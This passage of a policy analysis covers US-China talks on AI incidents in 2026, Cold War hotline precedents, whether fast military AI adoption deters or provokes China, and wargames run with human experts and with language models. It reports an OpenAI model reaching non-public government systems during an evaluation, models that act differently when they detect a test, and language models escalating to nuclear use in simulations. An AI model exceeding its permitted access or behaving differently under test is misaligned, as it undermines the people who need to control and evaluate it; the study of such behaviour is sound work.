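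On September 20, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026) for the Associated Press. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, which does not mention the proposal. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept US chip export controls out of the discussion.

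Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). This explains why both governments later referred to a "next" exchange, and it means the talks began as part of a negotiation over tariffs.

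### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments then published separate summaries of what they had agreed. Lonergan quotes both in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

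| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China-US AI Dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits; "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Human control | AI "must be kept under human control" | No equivalent in the passage on SI |
| Next exchange | In November | "By November 2026" |
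| Incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents |
| Military use of AI | Not mentioned in the lines on AI | Not mentioned in the lines on SI |

The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not just AI that exceeds human ability. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. Chinese officials still kept writing "AI". The difference would matter only if American officials later used the new name to limit the talks to the most advanced models.

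The line about human control is probably Xi's own position rather than a joint commitment, because China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) attributes the neighboring remarks on misuse to him. The American account omits the line, which fits the US preference for "human judgment" over "human control" at the UN talks in Geneva. Bessent also used "human judgment" in November, when he said he expected to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

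It is unclear from either account whether the dialogue covers military AI. The terms "AI" and "SI" are both broad enough to include an armed drone, and Bessent had spoken of incidents that affect national security. But his examples of what the two sides might discuss, such as testing advanced models before release, apply more to commercial developers than to armed forces. In a separate item at the summit, the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Pentagon had planned wider contacts of this kind in its January defense strategy, also without mentioning AI.

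### Did the November exchange take place?

The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or named anyone who attended one.

On October 8, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the US-China AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the question to the department in charge (华尔街见闻, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). In a speech on November 10, Bessent described the dialogue as still being set up, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*). A week later, the governments had still not announced a date for the first meeting (Mercer, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain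 Unclear*).

Officials could have met privately, or within the trade talks as they did in September. They may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. In any case, there is no public sign that the defense ministries or armed forces took part.

The summit produced the first statement of 2026 that deals directly with military AI. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments do not appear to have published a joint text of the agreement. However, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called at the meeting for AI to stay under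 human control.

As Bessent described it, the agreement is broader than the 2024 statement, because it covers every military decision that uses AI, not only the use of nuclear weapons. It is also looser, because a person could count as involved in an attack just by launching the autonomous weapon that carries it out. The United States could therefore comply with the agreement and still field every autonomous weapon that Directive 3000.09 allows. If the two governments want the agreement to prevent accidents, they will have to specify which decisions a person must make and when.

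### How an incident channel would work

Bessent said either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. Mercer notes neither side has published who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. But the basic steps are easy enough to work out.

A software fault could cause an uncrewed American boat in the South China Sea to misclassify a Chinese patrol drone's approach as an attack and shoot the drone down.

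1. The boat's operators notice that it has fired and find out why.
2. Their headquarters decides whether this counts as an incident and gets permission to disclose it.
3. An American duty officer sends a message with the time and place, a statement that the shot was unintended and a description of what US forces are doing to prevent another.
4. A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt and passes the message to the commanders who are deciding how to respond.
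5. Those commanders compare the message with their own radar data and decide whether to believe it.
6. Both sides order nearby systems to hold fire, and the Americans send more information as they learn it.

Even if everyone does this well, it might take 40 minutes. Two automated forces that fire every ten seconds could each shoot 240 times in that time. A channel therefore cannot stop the opening of a flash war. That would require people to have set limits on the weapons beforehand. But a channel could still help at 2:40 a.m., when Chinese leaders have to judge whether the United States has begun a campaign, because a prompt admission of error would give them a reason to wait.

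### Where it could fail

The two governments have to agree on what counts as an incident, and a real case Mercer mentions shows how hard this could be. In June 2026, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. If the same thing happened to a Chinese ministry, American officials might consider it too minor to report, while Chinese officials might see it as an American intrusion into a government network.

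Lonergan adds that Chinese leaders worry about AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. They might want an alert when a foreign model spreads forbidden political material, which American officials would be unlikely to accept as an incident. If the threshold for an alert is too low, both sides will send so many that officers stop reading them, but a threshold that is too high will keep them from using the channel in the ambiguous cases it is meant for.

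Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for weapons than for commercial models. In the example, the American message would reveal that a certain boat can misread a drone's approach. The Navy may have a hundred boats with the same software, and a Chinese commander could try to trigger the fault. American officers would have good reason to delay the message until engineers had fixed the problem, but by then it would be too late to calm anyone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, proposes starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public, according to China Daily. That would be a sensible way to build the habit of sharing with commercial models, but such limited information would not tell a commander why a drone had just been shot down.

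Attribution creates two problems. A government may not know that a model made by one of its companies caused an incident, especially if a criminal group downloaded the model and ran it in a third country. And a government that admits responsibility may not be believed when it blames faulty software, because a deliberate attacker could say the same. The country it notifies would need some evidence, such as a visible withdrawal of the other boats. Christopher LaRoche warned in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, summarized by Mercer, that without shared criteria for giving notice and a shared understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

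China may also fail to answer. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks with the United States to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Beijing tends to withdraw military contact when relations are bad, which is when Washington most wants it.

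China did not suspend trade talks in 2022, which is an argument for keeping the AI channel with trade officials. But a trade official who receives a message about a sunken drone at 2 a.m. still has to find the right commander and convince them. The safest arrangement would probably be one official contact who is always available and has a tested connection to each military's operations center.

### What the Cold War measures did

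Lonergan argues that the dialogue and channel are confidence-building measures, meant to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. She does not consider them arms control, because they would not restrain either country's AI, change the balance between the two countries, or provide for enforcement or verification. She looks to the confidence-building measures that Washington and Moscow adopted in the Cold War for guidance, but expects today's politics and the nature of AI to create different difficulties and opportunities.

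The best-known measure is the hotline set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, when urgent messages between the US and Soviet leaders had taken hours to arrive. During the Middle East war of June 1967, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft toward it, in waters where Soviet warships were also operating. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that the aircraft were only going to investigate. An AI incident channel would similarly have to explain an alarming movement before the other side draws its own conclusion.

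In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. They also agreed to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. In 1972 they signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together and required naval officers to meet regularly to review problems.

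Both sides could apply the definitions in these measures. Officers can recognize a nuclear explosion or a near-collision, but the effects of a faulty model and a deliberate order may look the same from outside. The people who commanded the ships also ran the agreement on incidents at sea. Its closest modern equivalent would be rules for uncrewed boats and aircraft, such as a minimum distance or a signal that means "this vehicle has lost contact with its operator". Officers could check whether a boat had kept its distance without learning anything about its software.

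Such measures also have limits. The US-Soviet hotline had existed for twenty years when Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false missile warning in 1983, but it played no part in his decision, which he had only minutes to make.

### Why some doubt the talks

James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings audience in October that arms control is not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and that negotiators would lack the data they need. He thought discussions of standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. His objection is to ambitious talks, so it is compatible with Lonergan's more modest view of what the two governments have agreed.

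A more serious doubt concerns what each side wants. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks slowing down would help China catch up, and Lonergan quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He agreed to the alert system in September but expressed reluctance to add guardrails. Bessent said in May that the United States could talk because it was ahead, which also makes the dialogue look fragile. China Daily cites a Bloomberg estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores in October, down from about 9% in May. If American officials will talk only when they have a comfortable lead, they may soon lose interest. But a closer race could equally persuade them that they have more to fear from Chinese accidents.

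Some American arguments for talks could also give Chinese officials a reason to disclose as little as possible. Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat in China, told an audience in July that dialogue gives the United States "visibility into where China is going". In remarks that Chow quotes, she added that refusing to talk would make it harder to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

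Disputes in the wider relationship could also interrupt the talks. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen summit. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal among the tests facing the improvement in relations. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the September meeting left the dispute over Taiwan unresolved. The two countries' automated forces are most likely to meet near Taiwan, and China has already cut off military talks over Taiwan once.

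The case for continuing the talks is that they do not slow either country's AI, so they require no sacrifice from a president who wants to win the AI race. They could also make progress on technical questions that are not especially secret. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to contain a model during testing and how to test one that behaves differently when it detects a test. Better answers to both would make each side's systems safer, even if neither side used the incident channel.

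In a 2021 position paper quoted by Lonergan, China also warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and the "escalation of conflicts", a fear that American policy documents leave out. American negotiators could use that text as a starting point if they want to discuss weapons, though it does not show how China would behave in a crisis. The simplest way to begin would be to add uncrewed systems to the agenda of the military crisis talks that both governments have agreed to speed up.

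## Does faster US adoption deter China or provoke escalation?

The Pentagon argues that adopting AI quickly deters China, while its critics argue that doing so makes escalation more likely. Both could be right, because the same policy might make a deliberate Chinese attack less likely and an accidental war more likely.

### The case that speed deters

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack by making the attack look too harmful to itself or too likely to fail. The argument for speed has three premises.

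One argument for deterrence is that a visible lead lowers an attacker's expected chance of success. Chinese planners who think American forces could find and hit an invasion fleet within minutes should expect the invasion to go badly. In the January 2026 Department of War memo, Hegseth listed advantages that he thought China could not easily match, including data from two decades of combat operations. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that rivals find it harder to bargain when they are unsure of each other's strength, so software that reduces uncertainty should support deterrence.

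Software is hard to use as a deterrent because rivals can't easily see what it can do. Chinese analysts can count aircraft carriers in satellite images, but they can't tell from those images how well a targeting model works. A demonstration good enough to convince Chinese officers might also help their engineers find a countermeasure.

The second premise, which was part of Replicator's appeal, is that large numbers of autonomous systems are hard to destroy in a first strike. A missile salvo can close an airfield, but thousands of drones spread across islands and ships offer no single target. If that is right, fielding many systems also makes a crisis safer, because neither side gains much by shooting first.

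The Belfer Center gives two reasons to doubt how much cheap, expendable drones would deter China. First, better defenses will probably limit what the drones can achieve. Second, China's most likely move is a blockade of Taiwan. In a blockade, fear of escalation would probably lead American leaders to restrict autonomous weapons to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines. The drones would therefore do less to deter a blockade than to deter an invasion.

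Hegseth relied mainly on the third premise, that falling behind invites attack. That premise has some force if China is catching up. At a defense forum in December 2026, Republican Senator Mike Rounds said that China had built its own version of an American network that links sensors to weapons, and had added AI over the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick 2026, *China’s Surging AI-Fueled ‘Kill Web’ Battle Networks*).

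But faster US adoption could also provoke escalation, because a government that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to attack before that happens. Chinese leaders could conclude that they have missed their chance to take Taiwan, or that they are about to miss it.

### The case that speed provokes

The opposing argument also has three premises, the first being that each side sees the other's rapid adoption as preparation for war. Drones that can defend Taiwan at short notice can usually attack just as quickly, so Chinese officers have to plan for both. CNAS (2024) proposed confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems mainly to avoid incidents that might inflame tensions between the United States and China.

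The second premise is that the gain from striking first grows. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz explains one way this could happen. Drones and software might track mobile missile launchers in real time, and sensors in narrow seas might detect submarines as they leave port. A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons in the first hours of a war has a reason to use them early, or to let local commanders launch them.

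Horowitz also gives the objections. A launcher can move after a drone spots it and before a missile arrives, and watching even the known routes of Chinese submarines would take a huge number of sensors. He expects countries that trust their ability to retaliate to take fewer risks with AI, so American tracking of Chinese launchers might push China toward riskier automation even if the tracking never worked well enough for an attack.

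The third premise is that people have less time to correct mistakes. Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexandre Velez-Green made this argument in 2019. James Johnson, another scholar of nuclear strategy, has argued that short deadlines and opaque software could also disrupt the careful signals rivals send in a crisis. But Horowitz also points out that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and that software that detects a missile launch sooner gives them more time to think.

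Horowitz appears on both sides because he thinks researchers do not yet have enough evidence to choose between them, or to make even a modest claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *n* be the number of encounters in a year between the two sides' automated systems, *p* the chance that a system makes a dangerous error in any one encounter, and *c* the chance that people correct such an error in time. An encounter then produces an uncorrected error with probability *p*(1 − *c*). The chance of at least one in the year is:

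1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))^*n*

All the numbers below are invented, since nobody has published real ones.

| Case | Encounters | Chance of error | Chance of correction | Risk of at least one uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower systems | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 5% |
| Faster systems | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 22% |
| Faster, with half the encounters | 250 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 12% |
| Faster, with a fifth of the encounters | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 5% |
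| Faster, with more reliable software | 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 5% |

If speed cuts the chance of correcting an error from 90% to 50%, the risk more than quadruples. Deterrence would have to prevent about four fifths of encounters to offset this. That seems unlikely, because fielding thousands more drones near Taiwan would probably produce more encounters. As the last row shows, software that makes a fifth as many errors would also offset the increase, which is an argument for the testing that Hegseth's deadlines discourage.

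However, the formula counts uncorrected errors, not all of which lead to war, and it leaves out deliberate attacks, which deterrence is mainly supposed to prevent. If one uncorrected error in twenty led to war, faster adoption would raise the yearly risk of accidental war from about 0.25% to 1.2%. It would still be worthwhile on this measure if it cut the chance of a deliberate attack by more than one percentage point, say from 4% to 2%. If half of all uncorrected errors led to war, the accidental risk would rise from about 2.5% to 12%, and no plausible gain in deterrence would make up for that.

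The most important unknown may be how often governments let a mistaken shot turn into a war. There is some historical reason for optimism when the shot kills nobody. In 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike on Iran after it shot down an American surveillance drone, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

The formula also treats encounters as independent, but real ones would not be. If every boat runs the same software, they all share its faults, so most years might pass without an error and then a dozen could occur in one week. These errors would probably come in a crisis, when systems meet most often in unfamiliar conditions and officers have the least time to correct mistakes.

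### What human wargames have found

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on a real crisis, so researchers use games. Three with human players bear on the argument.

In a wargame RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems. This is worrying because a government might loosen human control in a crisis to look determined. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals to de-escalate.

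Another RAND finding, that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, weakens the deterrence case. One plausible reason is that an enemy who sinks a destroyer kills Americans and has to expect a response, while one who sinks a drone may not. The lack of a crew also makes drones safer in an accident. RAND ran a single exploratory game, which shows that such escalation can happen among people playing seriously, but not how often it would.

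CSIS ran a more controlled test in 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They played a fictional nuclear-armed state in a crisis over a small ally. The organizers randomly split them into two groups and gave one group an estimate of how far the rival had adopted AI, while the other group knew little about it. Everything else was the same, and the rival followed a script that escalated in each of three rounds.

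In the first round, before the rival's first military strike, the players' strategies did not differ significantly between the groups. More than 60% in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and sanctions, instead of relying on force alone. CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The result is weaker than that because a test with 29 players can miss all but large effects. The organizers varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how fast either side's weapons reacted. The rival was also scripted, so an escalation spiral could not develop. Nor does the result support the idea that a visible lead deters, since knowing how far the rival had adopted AI did not clearly change how players responded.

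The players' discussions are more useful. Some feared the rival's automated warning system would misread extra surveillance flights as preparation for an attack. Others thought software trained on past events would rarely predict war, because wars are rare. Players who did not know the rival's capabilities put more effort into diplomacy and wanted both sides to understand each other's systems better.

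The largest of the three games most closely resembles the accident that critics fear. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) divided 214 experts into 48 teams that advised an American president. In the scenario, many small Chinese militia vessels approached a US carrier group near Taiwan. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied how accurate they said the weapon was and how well trained they said its crew was. In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews.

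China's response to the accident affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This is partly reassuring, because experts who reacted to China's behavior would presumably have responded to restraint too. However, if experts give similar advice about an accurate weapon and an inaccurate one, a test report may not make leaders much more careful about using the weapon in the first place.

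The teams had time to talk between moves, and people made every decision. The game therefore tests how leaders might react after an accident, not whether two automated forces would exchange fire before leaders knew about it.

### Simulations with language models

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders. These studies matter because the Pentagon now uses language models in planning, where a model's suggestions could influence a commander's decisions. The studies cannot show how the software in a drone would behave, since that is usually a different kind of program.

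Before language models, US military attempts to replace wargame players with computers led to more "rational" play but also more use of nuclear weapons, according to research that Lamparth and colleagues cite. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use.

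Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan scenario to three OpenAI models. The models' choices matched the experts' on about half of the 21 possible actions. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, which suggests the models did not simulate real people well. All three models are now obsolete, so these results are mostly of historical interest.

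*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be a bluff.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in Payne's games when it faced a deadline. Its highest action typically scored 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one, on a scale where 125 is nuclear signaling, 450 is the use of a tactical nuclear weapon and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. A model that seems cautious in an unhurried test may therefore give very different advice under time pressure, and speeding up a war creates time pressure. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

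Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The games also included accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that side. This happened at least once in 86% of games, and the opponent could not tell whether the action was deliberate. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, in one game.

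The design of these games probably encouraged aggression. Every game had a winner, and the models had nothing real at stake. In the scenarios about a rising power, the models always reasoned that they should act before it was too late, but the instructions had told at least one side that its opportunity might not come again. The games are therefore poor evidence that a real government would attack if its opportunity were running out.

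*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models without the back-and-forth of a game, which allowed a much larger sample. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered each version of each scenario five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and nuclear use made up less than 2% of any model's answers.

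The more practical finding is that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might change the advice. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than the United States (10%), though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

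Some language models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). In the study, nine models played a country with nuclear weapons against one without them, in a contest over an invented resource.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their benchmark does not show whether the models are more aggressive or less consistent than officials. It also offered a fixed list of options, which left out choices such as asking for more information. But the results are a good reason to test how any model that helps with crisis planning responds to deadlines and repeated questions. The results apply only to the versions tested, so if the Pentagon deploys new models within 30 days of release, someone would have to repeat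 the tests about as often as it deploys them.

### China's military AI programs

China was interested in military AI well before the American shift of 2025. Its 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In April 2024, the South China Morning Post reported on articles in which researchers from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, called AI a priority for "new combat forces" and wrote that it could in some cases make complex tactical decisions independently.

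The clearest recent official Chinese text is Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), an account of a Politburo study session on July 30, 2026. It reports that Xi called for wider military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the gradual creation of "an intelligent military system". He tied this to China's goals for the PLA's centenary in 2027. He also asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions and for the Communist Party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces. The account does not mention the United States. Lonergan notes that AI is also central to China's latest five-year plan.

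One visible Chinese program is Atlas, a drone swarm system with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Chinese state television first showed the whole system at work in March 2026. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) quotes an institute of the state-owned electronics company CETC as writing that China is moving from small demonstrations to "systematic deployment and large-scale application". CETC has an interest in sounding optimistic, but the institute also warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat, a warning that could also apply to American demonstrations.

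The network that Rounds described could matter more than any swarm. It combines data from aircraft, ships, ground sensors and satellites so that Chinese forces can find and strike distant targets, such as American ships, more quickly. Rounds has access to classified intelligence, but he was speaking at a forum where warnings about China help make the case for defense spending.

The Party's control over the PLA may slow some kinds of automation. Writers in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, have argued that drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command and pointed to Delta, the Ukrainian software that shares battlefield information with frontline units, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026). American analysts doubt that the Party will let junior officers decide for themselves. If they are right, Chinese forces may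 require more human approvals than American forces do. But a government that distrusts its officers might prefer software that carries out central orders exactly, which could leave fewer people able to question a mistake.

### How China has responded to American acceleration

Chinese officials have publicly criticized the American shift while continuing their own programs. On March 11, 2026, a reporter asked China's defense ministry about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of commercial AI, and about reports that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. The spokesman, Jiang Bin, replied that all relevant weapons must stay under human control. He opposed using a lead in AI to pursue "absolute military dominance", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

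Jiang also warned that a dystopia like the one in *The Terminator* "could one day come true". The Daily Tribune (2026) printed that line from a news agency report, but Xinhua's English version left it out.

Hegseth hopes that American dominance in AI will deter China, but the Chinese ministry called that ambition a threat to other countries' sovereignty. Its response suggests that Chinese officials have noticed the language of dominance and find it useful to quote. It does not show that deterrence has failed, since a government that felt deterred would be unlikely to say so.

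A week earlier, a reporter had asked the foreign ministry about Pentagon talks with AI companies on tools to search China's power grids for weaknesses. The reporter quoted someone familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who called the plan "a response to what's coming out of China". The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that the United States had long been "the leading source of instability in cyberspace" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026)). Each side presented itself as reacting to the other, as the first premise of the escalation case predicts. But governments also talk this way when they have already decided to act for other reasons.

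In June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that the military use of AI had become "an irreversible trend", according to a summary from Fudan University (2026). He added that China gives priority to preventing risks, but since he considers the trend irreversible, he was not proposing that China stop using AI in its military.

Chinese scholars have followed the American documents closely. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) interprets the January memo as an attempt to bring Silicon Valley's rapid iteration to the military. It also says that buying from many suppliers weakens any one company's ability to impose limits. Its main concern is accountability. A second Fudan analysis, *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), describes NSPM-11 as an instruction to speed up adoption.

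Others worried more about rivalry. In a Chinese journal of international studies in 2026, Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo cited earlier research that found Trump's second-term AI strategy more confrontational and less concerned with governance. Another scholar, quoted by Fudan University, warned that the Pentagon's push could fuel a global arms race. These are academics, and the PLA keeps most of its assessments of American policy secret, so public criticism may differ from the advice Chinese commanders receive.

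### Did US policy cause any Chinese change?

Showing that American policy changed China's behavior would require a Chinese decision made after January 2025, a sign that American policy influenced it, and some reason to think China would not have made it anyway. No public case appears to meet all three conditions.

The timing suggests that the US shift did not greatly influence China's main programs. China had set its 2027 goals and made AI a military priority before Trump returned to office. Hegseth signed his memo two months before the broadcast, and Atlas is a working system of three vehicles, so its engineers had very probably started before the memo.

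The war in Ukraine is a better documented influence on China. China has studied it more systematically than any other outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026), although it is hard to learn from a war one is not fighting. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update* (2026) cites a report in *The Economist*, based on anonymous sources, that PLA soldiers have trained in drone warfare at a Russian base near Volgograd. The *PLA Daily* article uses a Ukrainian system, rather than an American one, as its example of fast decisions.

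The acceleration that Rounds described is the best candidate for an effect of US policy, because it came in the year after the policy changed. But AI models also improved greatly that year, and China could study the war in Iran as well as the one in Ukraine. Chinese officers may have learned more about the value of automation from the Iran campaign, in which AI helped strike 13,000 targets, than from any US policy document. The Pentagon would probably have used Maven in that campaign under the older policy too.

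There is clearer evidence that China influences American policy. Biden's officials designed Replicator to offset China's larger forces, and the AI Action Plan directed the Pentagon to adjust its adoption to match its rivals'. American policy has been partly a response to China since at least 2023. China's programs could likewise be partly a response to the United States, even if Chinese officials never wrote that down.

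Faster US adoption could still change Chinese behavior in ways that would be hard to see from outside. Chinese commanders who expect American drones to react within seconds might remove an approval step from their own air defenses or authorize a ship's captain to fire sooner. These changes would require no new program or announcement, and they would affect the chance of correcting an error more directly than another drone swarm would.
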